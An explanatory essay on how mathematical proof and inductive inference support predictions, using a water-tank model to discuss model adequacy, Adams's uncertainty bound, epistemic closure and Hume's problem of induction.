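# Mathematical proof and empirical induction as grounds for trusting a model's predictions

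## Proof, induction and the step from a model to the world

Mathematical proof and inductive inference are two ways of supporting a prediction. A proof shows that the prediction follows from stated assumptions. Inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone concludes that a pump will work tomorrow because it has worked every day this year. Engineers often use both for the same machine, calculating what the design must do and then running the machine to check. How the two relate is an old subject in logic and in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and it matters in practice whenever a person or a machine acts on a mathematical model's predictions.

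A model here is a mathematical description of part of the world, consisting of a few quantities and the rules by which they may change. A world model is a model of an environment, including how the environment responds to the actions of an agent, such as a person, a robot or a program.

An axiom is a statement that a proof starts from without proving. When someone reasons about a model, its rules serve as axioms. A theorem is a statement that follows from axioms by logical steps. A prediction is a claim about something nobody has yet observed, usually a future event. "Every sequence of levels that obeys these rules stays below 10" is a theorem if the rules imply it. "The tank behind the workshop will not overflow on Friday" is a prediction about a physical tank.

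### Deduction, inductive inference and mathematical induction

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with two false premises: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Most logicians hold that validity depends on an argument's form alone, so a reader can check it without knowing anything about toasters, but judging soundness also requires knowing whether the premises are true. An argument with a false premise fails to support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still happen to be true.

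Inductive inference carries no guarantee of this kind. If we infer that the next emerald will be green because every emerald examined so far has been green, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* adds that such inferences are "ampliative", the philosopher Charles Peirce's word for inferences whose conclusions go beyond the content of their premises, and that new information can undermine them. Someone who expects the pump to work tomorrow should think again on hearing that a bearing cracked overnight, even though the record of past days is still true. By contrast, adding premises to a valid argument can never make it invalid. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose work began the modern debate, argued that no proof can show that the future will resemble the past.

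Despite its name, mathematical induction is a rule of deduction and does not generalize from examined cases. Suppose a statement holds for 0, and whenever it holds for a number *n* it also holds for *n* + 1. Then it holds for 1, therefore for 2, and so on for every natural number. Fabiano and Sotala point out in *Induction* that the conclusion follows necessarily from the premises, so the problem of justifying inductive inference does not apply to mathematical induction.

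### What it takes to know

A true belief about the future is not always knowledge. If William feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, he was right but did not know it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives this example and sets out the account that most modern discussion starts from: a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Philosophers disagree about what justification consists in. Some hold that it depends only on the believer's evidence, while reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce far more true beliefs than false ones.

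Few epistemologists now think that these conditions suffice. The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who takes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and happens to find water under a rock. The traveller's belief that there was water there was reasonable, but it was true by luck. Edmund Gettier made cases of this type famous in 1963. In his two cases, the believer infers a truth from a reasonable but false belief. One proposed repair adds the condition that knowledge must not rest on any falsehood. That repair does not cover every case, and no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance. Still, it identifies a danger in reasoning from assumptions, which is that the conclusion can be true and the reasoning faultless while one of the assumptions is false.

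### A tank that stays within its limits

Water tanks are a common example in formal verification, which uses machine-checked steps to prove that a formal model of a system has a desired property. In the problem that *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) calls classical, a controller sets the flow once in every time interval, and the tank must not overflow before the controller can change the flow again. This section uses a simpler tank.

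- The tank holds 10 units of water, and at the start its level is somewhere between 0 and 10.
- A sensor reads the level once a minute.
- Water flows in at a rate that may vary but always lies between 0 and 2 units a minute.
- If the reading is 8 or more, a drain opens and removes 4 units a minute until the next reading. If the reading is below 8, the drain stays shut.

Write Lₙ for the level at minute *n*, and uₙ for the amount that flows in during the minute that follows. The model is then:

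Lₙ₊₁ = Lₙ + uₙ, if Lₙ is below 8

Lₙ₊₁ = Lₙ + uₙ − 4, if Lₙ is 8 or more

with uₙ always between 0 and 2. The theorem is that Lₙ lies between 0 and 10 for every *n*.

The proof uses mathematical induction. At minute 0 the level lies between 0 and 10 by assumption. Now suppose the level is in this range at minute *n*. There are two cases.

If the level is below 8, the drain is shut, so the level cannot fall. It can rise by at most 2, so a minute later it is at least 0 and still below 10.

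If the level is between 8 and 10, the drain is open. Over the next minute the level falls by at least 4 − 2 = 2 units and at most 4, so it ends between 8 − 4 = 4 and 10 − 2 = 8.

Either way, the level is between 0 and 10 at minute *n* + 1, which completes the proof. The level also stays within these limits between readings. With the drain shut it only rises towards a value below 10, and with the drain open it falls throughout the minute because water leaves faster than it can enter.

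This property is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every allowed step preserves it. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) handles a similar tank, with an alarm level and an overflow level, by checking that no permitted flow leads from a safe level to an unsafe one. The method can also treat the levels as unknowns and work out which values would make the tank safe. For the tank above, the same two-case proof works whenever *a* + *u* is at most *C*, *u* is at most *d*, and *d* is at most *a*, where *C* is the capacity, *a* is the reading that opens the drain, *u* is the greatest inflow and *d* is the drain's rate. With the numbers given, *a* + *u* is 8 + 2 = 10, which equals the capacity, so the first condition holds with no margin.

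The theorem covers infinitely many minutes and every pattern of inflow within the stated range, and nobody had to observe a tank to prove it.

### The same tank judged by its record

Now suppose an observer knows nothing about the drain except that it went 1,000 minutes without overflowing. If the chance of an overflow is the same number *p* in every minute and the minutes are independent, the probability of *n* minutes without an overflow is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) explains the usual upper bound on *p*, which is the largest value at which a clean record would still have a probability of 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. For 1,000 minutes, this "rule of three" gives 0.3% a minute.

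The bound means that if the true chance were higher than 0.3%, a clean record of this length would turn up less than one time in twenty. A chance of 0.3% a minute would still produce about four overflows a day on average. The observer would need three million clean minutes, or nearly six years, to lower the bound to one in a million. No finite record can lower it to zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a count of zero indicates a low probability but does not imply that the probability is zero.

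The figure also depends on the two suppositions. Consecutive minutes in one tank are not independent, because the water left over from one minute is there at the start of the next. The 1,000 minutes would therefore have to come from well-separated times or from many similar tanks. More seriously, the bound applies to tomorrow only if tomorrow's minutes have the same *p* as those in the record.

A Bayesian observer has to choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*, and then update it on the record. The choice matters a great deal when nothing has yet gone wrong. Winkler and colleagues consider a new radiology contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A prior built around the old agent's known risk, 15 in 10,000, gives a corresponding 95% point of 0.11%. Different priors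 that statisticians regard as neutral also give different results. An observer of the tank who had learned about the drain would have good reason to start from a low *p*, and that reason would come from the model rather than the count of minutes.

### When the inflow reaches 3

Suppose the level reads 7.9 and the inflow reaches 3 units a minute for the next minute. The drain stays shut because the reading is below 8. The level would reach 7.9 + 3 = 10.9, but the tank holds only 10 units, so 0.9 units of water overflow.

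The proof is still correct. The theorem covers only sequences in which the inflow never exceeds 2, and in this sequence it did. Someone who had argued "the level always stays between 0 and 10, so this tank will not overflow" would have reasoned validly from a premise that was false of this tank. The overflow does not refute the record either, since one overflow in 1,001 minutes is compatible with a chance below 0.3%.

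The prediction needed a further premise, which the proof does not contain. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. In every sequence that the model allows, the level stays between 0 and 10.
2. Over the coming year, this tank will behave only in ways that the model allows.
3. Therefore this tank will not overflow in the coming year.

The argument is valid. Line 1 is the theorem. Line 2 is a claim of model adequacy, meaning that the world behaves only in ways the model allows, in the respects and over the period that matter. This claim can be false if the pipe, the sensor or the valve behaves differently from the model. For example, if the sensor reads 0.1 too low, a true level of 8.05 appears as 7.95, the drain stays shut, and an ordinary inflow of 2 raises the water to 10.05.

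A model can be adequate without being complete. The tank's model omits the temperature of the water and the colour of the paint, and it would still be adequate if the real inflow always stayed within the range from 0.5 to 1.5. Smith (1985) observes in *The Limits of Correctness* that every model must leave things out to be usable. An omission matters if it can affect the outcome. Smith recalls that on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. On Smith's account, a proof that the program met its specification (the formal statement of what it was meant to do) would have given no reason to expect the mistake to be discovered, because the model did not match the world in a crucial respect.

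A prediction that the tank will not overflow can also be true by luck. Suppose that the surge to 3 comes when the level is 4. The water rises to 7 and nothing spills. An operator who relied on the theorem, and had good grounds for thinking that the inflow never exceeds 2, would have had a justified true belief that the tank would not overflow that minute. But, as in Gettier's cases, the belief rested on a falsehood, and it was true only because the level happened to be low enough when the surge came.

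Line 2 is easy to overlook because the word "tank" refers to both the equations and the steel vessel. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, calls the confusion of a mathematical model with the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification. He considers it natural, even helpful, while a mathematician is searching for a proof, but an error once the proof is done. The theorem gives a fact about the world if the model fits closely enough. He writes that there is usually no way to prove mathematically that it does. Sometimes the grounds for trusting the fit are very good, for instance when people have built the thing themselves and understand it well. More typically, the grounds come from experience of using the model to predict.

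Specialists in verification state the same condition. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, write that properties proved of a model hold for the real system if the system fits the model, and that any model deviates from reality somewhere. Their later *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) therefore adds monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs, and a fallback controller for when a check fails. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020), which discusses formal verification for AI, likewise lists the description of the environment among the things a verifier must assume are correct.

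An engineer who doubts line 2 might try to prove it. The pump that feeds the tank has a motor of limited power, so a model of the pump may imply that the inflow cannot exceed 2. That would be a second theorem, and applying it to the real pump would require another premise of the same kind as line 2. The engineer might instead infer line 2 by induction from years of measurements in which the inflow never exceeded 2. Can anyone prove that a model will be adequate over some future period without relying at some point on another premise of adequacy or on induction? If not, what does a person with both the theorem and the record have that a person with only the record lacks?

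## What a proof passes on from its premises

The argument that the tank will not overflow in the coming year is valid, but operators are seldom certain of its premises and sometimes make mistakes in reasoning. The proof's support for the prediction depends on how certain they are of the premises and how likely they are to have made a mistake.

### Closure

Closure is the principle that someone who knows a premise and correctly deduces a conclusion from it also knows the conclusion. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, states it for a single premise: if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q. The "because" is needed, since someone who knows P but believes Q out of wishful thinking does not know Q, even if P implies it.

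Most philosophers accept closure unless someone gives them a strong reason not to, and Fred Dretske thought he had one. A zoo visitor sees an animal in the zebra pen that looks like a zebra, and apparently knows that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule disguised as one. Yet the visitor has done nothing to rule out a disguised mule, which would look just the same. Dretske argued that the visitor knows the premise but not the conclusion.

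In the tank example, the gauge shows 6, so the operator believes that the level is 6. If the level is 6, it follows that the gauge is not stuck at 6 while the tank holds 9 units. On Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, as on Dretske's, the operator knows the level but does not know that the gauge isn't stuck in this way. Nozick held that you know something only if you would not have believed it, by the same method, had it been false. If the level were 5, a working gauge would show 5 and the operator would not believe it was 6. But if the gauge were stuck at 6 while the tank held 9 units, the operator would still believe that it was not stuck.

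Critics object that Nozick's theory permits very odd statements, such as "I know the level is 6, but I don't know that the gauge isn't stuck at 6 with 9 units in the tank." It also fits predictions badly. Alspector-Kelly describes Jonathan Vogel's example, in which you left a glass of lemonade with ice cubes on a patio in 95° heat four hours ago. You know that the ice has melted. But you would still believe this if someone had moved the glass to the fridge, so the theory implies that you don't know it. By the same standard, hardly anyone could know on Thursday that a tank will not overflow on Friday, since an overflow on Friday would not change what they believed on Thursday.

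Other philosophers require instead that the belief could not easily have been false. This condition, called safety, usually preserves closure, but it leads to a difficulty. Someone with little money knows that they cannot afford a safari next week. It follows that they will not win this week's lottery, but most people would deny that they know this, since a slightly different fall of the balls would make them the winner. A defender of closure has to say either that they know they will lose or that they do not know they cannot afford the safari. Closure can therefore count against a premise. An engineer who claims to know that the inflow will not exceed 2 all year is committed to saying that no valve upstream will fail and let in more. If she would not claim to know that, she should reconsider the premise.

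### The preface and the lottery

Most useful proofs have several premises. The corresponding principle is that if you know each premise, and believe Q because together they imply it, then you know Q. This principle is harder to defend.

In the preface paradox, an author has checked and believes every claim in a book, but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. If the book makes 1,000 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the chance that every claim is true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The author therefore has good reason to doubt that all the claims are true, despite having good reason to believe each one.

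The lottery paradox has the same structure. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) discusses a version with a million tickets. For each ticket, the premise that it will lose is almost certain. Together these premises imply that no ticket will win, which is almost certainly false.

One reply is that the lottery is no counterexample because nobody knows a given ticket will lose, however long the odds. Alspector-Kelly points out that this reply does not help with the preface, whose author may know each of the 1,000 claims by any ordinary standard. Anyone who keeps the many-premise principle must then accept that the author can know something improbable on the author's own evidence, a view Timothy Williamson defends. Philosophers who find this too strange can keep closure for one premise and give it up for many, but then they must allow that a person may know A and know B without knowing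 "A and B".

### Adams's bound

Probability theory gives a precise limit on how much certainty a valid argument can lose. Define the uncertainty of a statement, written *u*, as the probability that it is false. If premises A₁, …, Aₙ together imply C, then:

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

The philosopher Ernest Adams first drew attention to this result's importance for logic, in work that began with *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965).

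Since the argument is valid, C can be false only if at least one premise is false. So the probability that C is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. For two premises, the latter is u(A₁) + u(A₂) minus the probability that both are false, so it cannot exceed u(A₁) + u(A₂). Adding premises one at a time extends this bound to any number of premises.

Edgington illustrates the two-premise case with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. If both matches are laid lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if one premise has probability 0.9 and the other 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

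For the tank, suppose that someone has checked the starting level and that the operator gives these probabilities to the remaining premises:

- The inflow will stay between 0 and 2 units a minute all year: 0.99.
- The drain will open when it should and remove 4 units a minute: 0.995.
- The sensor will read correctly all year: 0.999.

The uncertainties are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001, which add up to 0.016, so the probability that the tank will not overflow is at least 0.984. This bound holds whether or not the three premises are independent. If they are, the probability that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999, or about 0.98406, which is only slightly higher. The prediction may be more probable than that, because the tank may not overflow even when a premise fails, as happened when the surge came at a level of 4. The operator would normally get probabilities like 0.99 by inductive inference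 from the records of this pump and others like it.

The bound cannot be tightened without further information. Adams and Levine prove in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if an argument needs all its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to a maximum of 1. For the tank, this would happen if no two premises ever failed together and every failure led to an overflow.

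The guarantee also depends on the period it covers. Suppose the sensor has a 0.999 probability of reading correctly on a single day. The argument for a whole year then needs 365 such premises, with a total uncertainty of 0.365. Adding 0.015 for the inflow and the drain leaves a guaranteed probability of only 0.62. After 1,000 days the sensor's uncertainty alone reaches 1, and the guaranteed probability falls to 0. The theorem holds for every minute *n*, but applying it to a distant minute requires the premises to hold until then, and doubts about them can accumulate.

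An engineer might add sensors so that the argument no longer depends on any single one. Adams and Levine show how much this helps. Suppose the controller follows the majority of three sensors, each with an uncertainty of 0.001 for the year. The conclusion that at least two will read correctly has a maximum uncertainty of 1.5 × 0.001 = 0.0015, which is higher than for one sensor because the sensors might always fail in pairs. If they fail independently, the uncertainty is only about 0.000003. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on independence, which Adams and Levine treat as an inductive assumption. They call some valid arguments "deceptively deductive" because their conclusions seem well supported only if one makes such an assumption.

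The bound assumes that degrees of confidence behave like probabilities. Edgington defends this as a useful idealisation, while accepting that people's confidence is rarely precise enough for small numerical differences to mean much. Rough figures are enough to show that a valid argument from a few nearly certain premises has a nearly certain conclusion, and that one from hundreds of such premises may not.

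### Arguments that add no support

A valid argument from well-supported premises can fail to give anyone a new reason to believe its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) distinguishes this failure of transmission from a failure of closure. Closure for justification requires only that a person who has justification for the premise, and knows what it implies, also has justification for the conclusion. Transmission requires that they have justification for the conclusion at least partly because of the premise and the deduction.

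Evidence for a premise often supports the conclusion drawn from it. If Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools three hours ago, that is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal dose, and therefore that he will soon die. But the support does not always carry over. Suppose Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins, and someone reasons, "This girl looks like Jessica, so she is Jessica, so she is not Jocelyn." Her looks are a reason to think she is Jessica only for someone who already has a reason to think she is not Jocelyn, so they cannot supply that reason. Her passport could support both conclusions without any earlier reason to rule out Jocelyn.

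The stuck gauge works like the twins. Suppose that, before looking, the operator assigns a probability of 0.001 to the gauge being stuck at 6 when there are 9 units of water, and that without this fault the chance of a reading of 6 is 0.1. After a reading of 6, the probability of the fault is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 0.0099. This is almost ten times higher than before, because the fault made that reading certain. The operator cannot use the reading as evidence against the fault by first concluding that the level is 6 and then deducing that the gauge is not stuck. A dipstick could provide such evidence, as the passport did.

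Many defenders of closure use this distinction to answer Dretske. They say the zoo visitor does know that the animal is not a disguised mule, but knows it from background information, such as that reputable zoos rarely deceive the public. Closure then holds even though the deduction adds nothing. Alspector-Kelly finds the reply incomplete because many people still feel that the visitor does not know this about the particular animal in the pen.

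The same problem can affect the main argument about the tank. An engineer without a flow meter might accept that the inflow never exceeds 2 only because she is already convinced that the tank will never overflow. The theorem then gives her no further reason to believe this, even if every premise is true. It would give her one if she had measured the flow or knew the pump's maximum output.

Some premises may be too basic for anyone to support independently. Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to rely without evidence on "cornerstones", including that their senses are reliable and that the future will be like the past. The main objection is that any risk that a cornerstone is false passes to the beliefs that depend on it, and being entitled to rely on the cornerstone doesn't reduce that risk.

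### Hume on fallible reasoners

All this assumes that the reasoner has made no mistake. Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that people are not entitled to assume this. He accepted that the rules of mathematics are infallible, but people make mistakes when they apply them. A careful reasoner should therefore consider how often similar reasoning has gone wrong before. Hume concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability", because this inference from experience yields only probability.

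Hume's evidence was how people treat proofs and calculations. A mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over a new proof, and still more so when his friends approve it. Merchants rely on the layout of their accounts to catch errors, as well as on the skill of the accountant. Modern epistemologists have reached a similar conclusion, that even single-premise closure faces a problem of accumulating risk. If someone starts from a mathematical truth that is beyond doubt and makes 1,000 one-premise deductions in a row, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the total chance of a mistake could be as high as 10%.

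Hume then argued that the reasoner's estimate of their own reliability may be mistaken, which is a reason for further doubt, and that the assessment of this doubt may be mistaken too. Successive doubts, he argued, reduce the original confidence until none remains. He did not claim that anyone could live by this argument, since people can no more stop forming judgements than they can stop breathing. He took this to show that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning.

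In *Reasoning* (2006), a modernised edition of a 1785 essay, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave several replies. An infinite series of shrinking doubts can have a finite sum. Doubts of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%. Checking one's reliability can increase confidence, just as inquiring into a witness's character can strengthen the testimony. A person who doubts a proof should reread it, since no rule of logic requires an endless series of estimates about estimates.

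These replies defeat the argument that confidence must fall to nothing. Reid was less successful against the claim that knowledge becomes probability. He objected that a real demonstration remains a demonstration whatever anyone thinks of it, and that an argument with a false step is not a proof. That is true of the proof, but Hume was concerned with how sure a person should be that they have one, and Reid agreed that everyone is fallible.

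Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this doubt, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The operator can instead treat "the person who checked this proof made no mistake" as one more premise about the world. The tank's proof is short, so this premise adds little uncertainty. If its uncertainty is 0.001, the total uncertainty for the tank rises from 0.016 to 0.017, and the guarantee falls to 0.983.

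### Proofs that nobody can survey

For other proofs, checking is the main difficulty. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that any map on a plane can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. They supposed that a smallest counterexample existed and showed that it must contain at least one of more than a thousand particular arrangements of regions. Each arrangement would make it possible to construct a smaller counterexample, which contradicts the supposition. Computers took more than a thousand hours to check the arrangements, and no person could go through all the steps by hand.

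Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians know the four-color theorem partly by something like an experiment. Mathematicians can normally survey a proof, meaning they can go through it and see that each step follows. For the crucial part of Appel and Haken's proof, they had only the report that a computer had run a program and obtained a certain result. To accept the theorem, they had to believe that the program was right and that the machine had run it correctly, and these are empirical beliefs. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem as proved changes what "proof" means.

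Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. In the same year Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that long calculations by hand had always required similar trust, so the computer had introduced nothing new in principle. Their reply keeps Tymoczko's empirical element and extends it to much of older mathematics, which is close to what Hume had said about accountants. Tyler Burge (1998) disputed Tymoczko's conclusion, arguing that a person may rely on a computer as they rely on memory, without making the computer's reliability part of their justification for the theorem.

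Later work reduced how much mathematicians had to trust. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant. People write proofs in this software, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Someone who accepts Gonthier's result need not trust the large programs that found the proof. They still rely on the kernel, the hardware and the formal statement of the theorem, and researchers have found bugs even in formally verified software.

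### Can anyone justify deduction?

The discussion so far has assumed that the rules of deduction are justified. Philosophers often ask what justifies induction, and the same question arises for deduction.

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he will not accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs a further premise, that if A, B and C are true, then Z must be true, and so on without end. The usual lesson is that a reasoner has to apply a rule of inference at some point, because adding the rule as another premise is not enough to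 reach the conclusion.

Susan Haack's *The Justification of Deduction* (1976) asks what entitles anyone to use deduction. Induction faces a familiar dilemma. A deductive justification of induction would prove too much, since inductive inferences sometimes lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and an inductive justification would be circular. Haack argues that deduction faces a parallel dilemma. An inductive justification would be too weak, because it could show only that deduction usually works, and a deductive one would be circular.

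Haack's main example is modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from "A" and "if A then B". One could defend it like this. Suppose that "A" and "if A then B" are both true. According to the truth table for "if", whenever both are true, B is true. Therefore B is true. But the last step uses modus ponens, the rule being defended. Haack shows that a bad rule can have a similar defence. "Modus morons" is the rule for inferring A from "if A then B" and "B", as if wet ground proved that it had rained. Suppose that "if A then B" and "B" are both true. According to the truth table, if A is true then B is true. B is true. Therefore A is true. This last step also uses the rule being defended, modus morons.

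Michael Dummett, in an earlier essay of the same title, held that such circularity can be harmless. The defence of modus ponens is circular only in that it uses the rule it defends; its conclusion is not among its premises. It can explain why the rule works to someone who already accepts it, but it could not persuade someone who rejects it. Haack's example shows that this reply is weak if it is meant to support the rule, because a believer in modus morons could say the same. Someone who defends induction by its past success could also say it.

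Paul Boghossian tried to explain why modus ponens deserves different treatment in *Knowledge of Logic* (2000) and *Blind Reasoning* (2003). He argued that a person who was not disposed to reason by modus ponens would not understand "if". Such a person could not state the doubt, so people are entitled to use the rule without first justifying it. One difficulty is Arthur Prior's invented word "tonk" (1960), whose rules allow someone to infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so that anything follows from anything. Rules that fix the meaning of a word can therefore be disastrous, and Boghossian had to restrict his claim to concepts without this defect. Timothy Williamson also objected that the logician Vann McGee plainly understands "if", yet has argued that modus ponens fails for some complicated conditionals.

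Haack's comparison shows that deduction has no justification independent of deduction. Axioms face a related limit, since no consistent theory with computable axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The two kinds of inference are still not equally risky, because a correct deductive step adds no uncertainty to that of its premises, while a correct inductive step can. A sceptic could object that this argument relies on deduction, but so does any use of the tank's record. For example, the observer had to solve an equation to put an upper bound on the chance of an overflow.

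## Hume's argument that no proof can show the future will resemble the past

The tank's clean record supports a prediction about tomorrow only if tomorrow's minutes will be like those in the record. Hume argued that nobody can prove such an assumption in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise*. He gave a shorter version in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748).

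### Relations of ideas and matters of fact

Hume divided the objects of human inquiry into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas include mathematical truths, such as the fact that three times five is half of thirty. People can discover them by thought alone, and Euclid's theorems would hold even if nature contained no circles or triangles. Matters of fact concern what exists or happens. Hume argued that denying one is never a contradiction, since "the sun will not rise tomorrow" is as intelligible as "the sun will rise tomorrow".

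Hume also held that people learn about causes only from experience. Someone who had never seen a collision could not work out what one billiard ball would do when another hit it. They could not rule out by reasoning alone that both balls would stop dead, or that the moving ball would bounce straight back.

Applied mathematics also depends on laws learned from experience. Hume's example is the law that a moving body's force depends on its quantity of matter and its velocity, which is why a small force can raise a great weight with the help of a machine. Geometry gives the right dimensions for the machine's parts, but people discovered the law itself by experience and could not have reached it by abstract reasoning. The proof about the tank likewise assumes the rules for the inflow and the drain.

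### The argument

Suppose that the inflow has stayed at or below 2 for 1,000 minutes, and the operator concludes that it will do so in the next minute. Hume asked what reasoning could lead from the record to the prediction. In a simplified form of the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument runs:

1. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this the uniformity principle.
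2. Any argument for the uniformity principle is either demonstrative or probable.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny.
4. Denying the uniformity principle is not contradictory, because we can conceive of a change in the course of nature.
5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that very principle.
6. An argument cannot support a principle that it presupposes.
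7. Therefore no argument supports the uniformity principle, and no reasoning leads from the record to the prediction.

Lines 3 and 4 concern proof. Hume illustrated line 4 by imagining something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Lines 5 and 6 concern inference from experience.

On the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia adopts, a "demonstrative" argument is one that people can follow a priori, meaning without relying on observation at any point. If the word meant only "valid", line 3 would be false. The argument from the tank's theorem and the model's adequacy is valid, yet a person can deny its conclusion, that this tank will not overflow in the coming year, without contradiction. Hume's argument therefore allows valid arguments to end in predictions if one of their premises is already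 about the future, as the claim of model adequacy is. On his view, nobody can establish such a premise by thought alone.

The operator cannot rely instead on the fact that predictions based on past records have mostly come true. Inferring that they will probably go on coming true assumes that future predictions will resemble past ones, which is the point at issue. Hume argued that appealing to hidden causes does not help either. Even if bread nourished people because it had a power to nourish, past experience shows at most that it had the power at that time. Similarly, an engineer who explains the tank's record by the limited power of the pump's motor still has to say why the motor will have the same limit next year.

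Some philosophers, including James Van Cleve and David Papineau, think that this kind of circle can be harmless, as Dummett thought about the defence of modus ponens. If reliabilists are right about justification, someone can gain a justified belief by following a reliable rule without first showing that it is reliable. But here too, a bad rule can be defended in a similar way. A "counterinductivist" expects the future to differ from the past. This policy has nearly always failed, so a counterinductivist should expect it to succeed next time. Papineau accepts that the argument from induction's past success cannot persuade a sceptic, and regards it as a check that people's beliefs about induction fit together.

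Hume still trusted experience, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority. He thought habit leads people from past experience to predictions. Scholars disagree about whether he also meant that such predictions are unjustified. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that people do not reach these beliefs by reasoning. On both readings, he denied that anyone could prove the uniformity principle.

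### Does conceiving a change show that it is possible?

Hume reasoned that if we can conceive of something, it involves no contradiction. This inference fails for some mathematical claims. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number. He evidently noticed no contradiction, but the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so it could not have been prime.

In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that some necessary truths can be learned only by experience. If water is H₂O, then nothing could be water without being H₂O. Yet chemists had to discover this, and before they did, people could imagine that water was something else. Perhaps the laws of nature are necessary in the same way. Someone who seems to imagine salt that will not dissolve in water may be imagining a different substance that looks like salt.

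Brian Ellis applied a similar idea to induction. He held that things belong to natural kinds, such as electrons or salt, and that each kind is by its nature disposed to behave in certain ways. On this view, a particle that did not repel electrons would not be an electron, so the law that electrons repel each other cannot change.

Beebee (2011), in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*, shows that this helps little with prediction. Suppose that the white, salty-tasting crystals in a salt cellar have always dissolved because they were salt, and salt is by nature soluble. The crystals in the salt cellar tomorrow might still not dissolve, because they may be another substance with the same appearance. Jadeite and nephrite, for example, are different minerals that look so similar that people call both of them jade. The word "electron" applies by definition only to particles with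 the right nature, so all future electrons will repel each other, but there may not be any future electrons. Particles of a new kind, which Beebee calls "schmelectrons", might take their place. The prediction needs the premise that the things around us will go on belonging to the same kinds, and Ellis's theory does not supply it.

Hume's conclusion about proof can also be reached without relying on conceivability. A conclusion does not follow from a set of premises if there is even one consistent case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose the inflow is 1 unit in each of the first 1,000 minutes and 3 units in the next. This sequence of numbers contains no contradiction, and it matches the operator's record of 1,000 minutes at 1 unit, yet its next term exceeds 2. Therefore no valid argument leads from that record and mathematics alone to the conclusion that the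 inflow will stay at or below 2. This remains true even if some undiscovered necessity prevents the pump from ever delivering 3 units, because the operator's premises do not include that necessity.

The example does not rule out a further premise about nature that people could know without observation. Several of Hume's critics have tried to provide one.

### A priori knowledge of nature

Immanuel Kant distinguished analytic propositions, such as "bachelors are unmarried men", from synthetic ones, such as "my bike tyre is flat". In these terms, Hume held that a priori reasoning can establish only analytic propositions. Kant thought it can establish some synthetic ones too, so he rejected line 3 of the argument. Hume had tried to derive the concept of a cause from experience. Kant argued that experience is possible only because the mind organises it using certain concepts, including the concept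 of a cause. He concluded that we can know, before observing anything in particular, that whatever we experience will follow causal laws.

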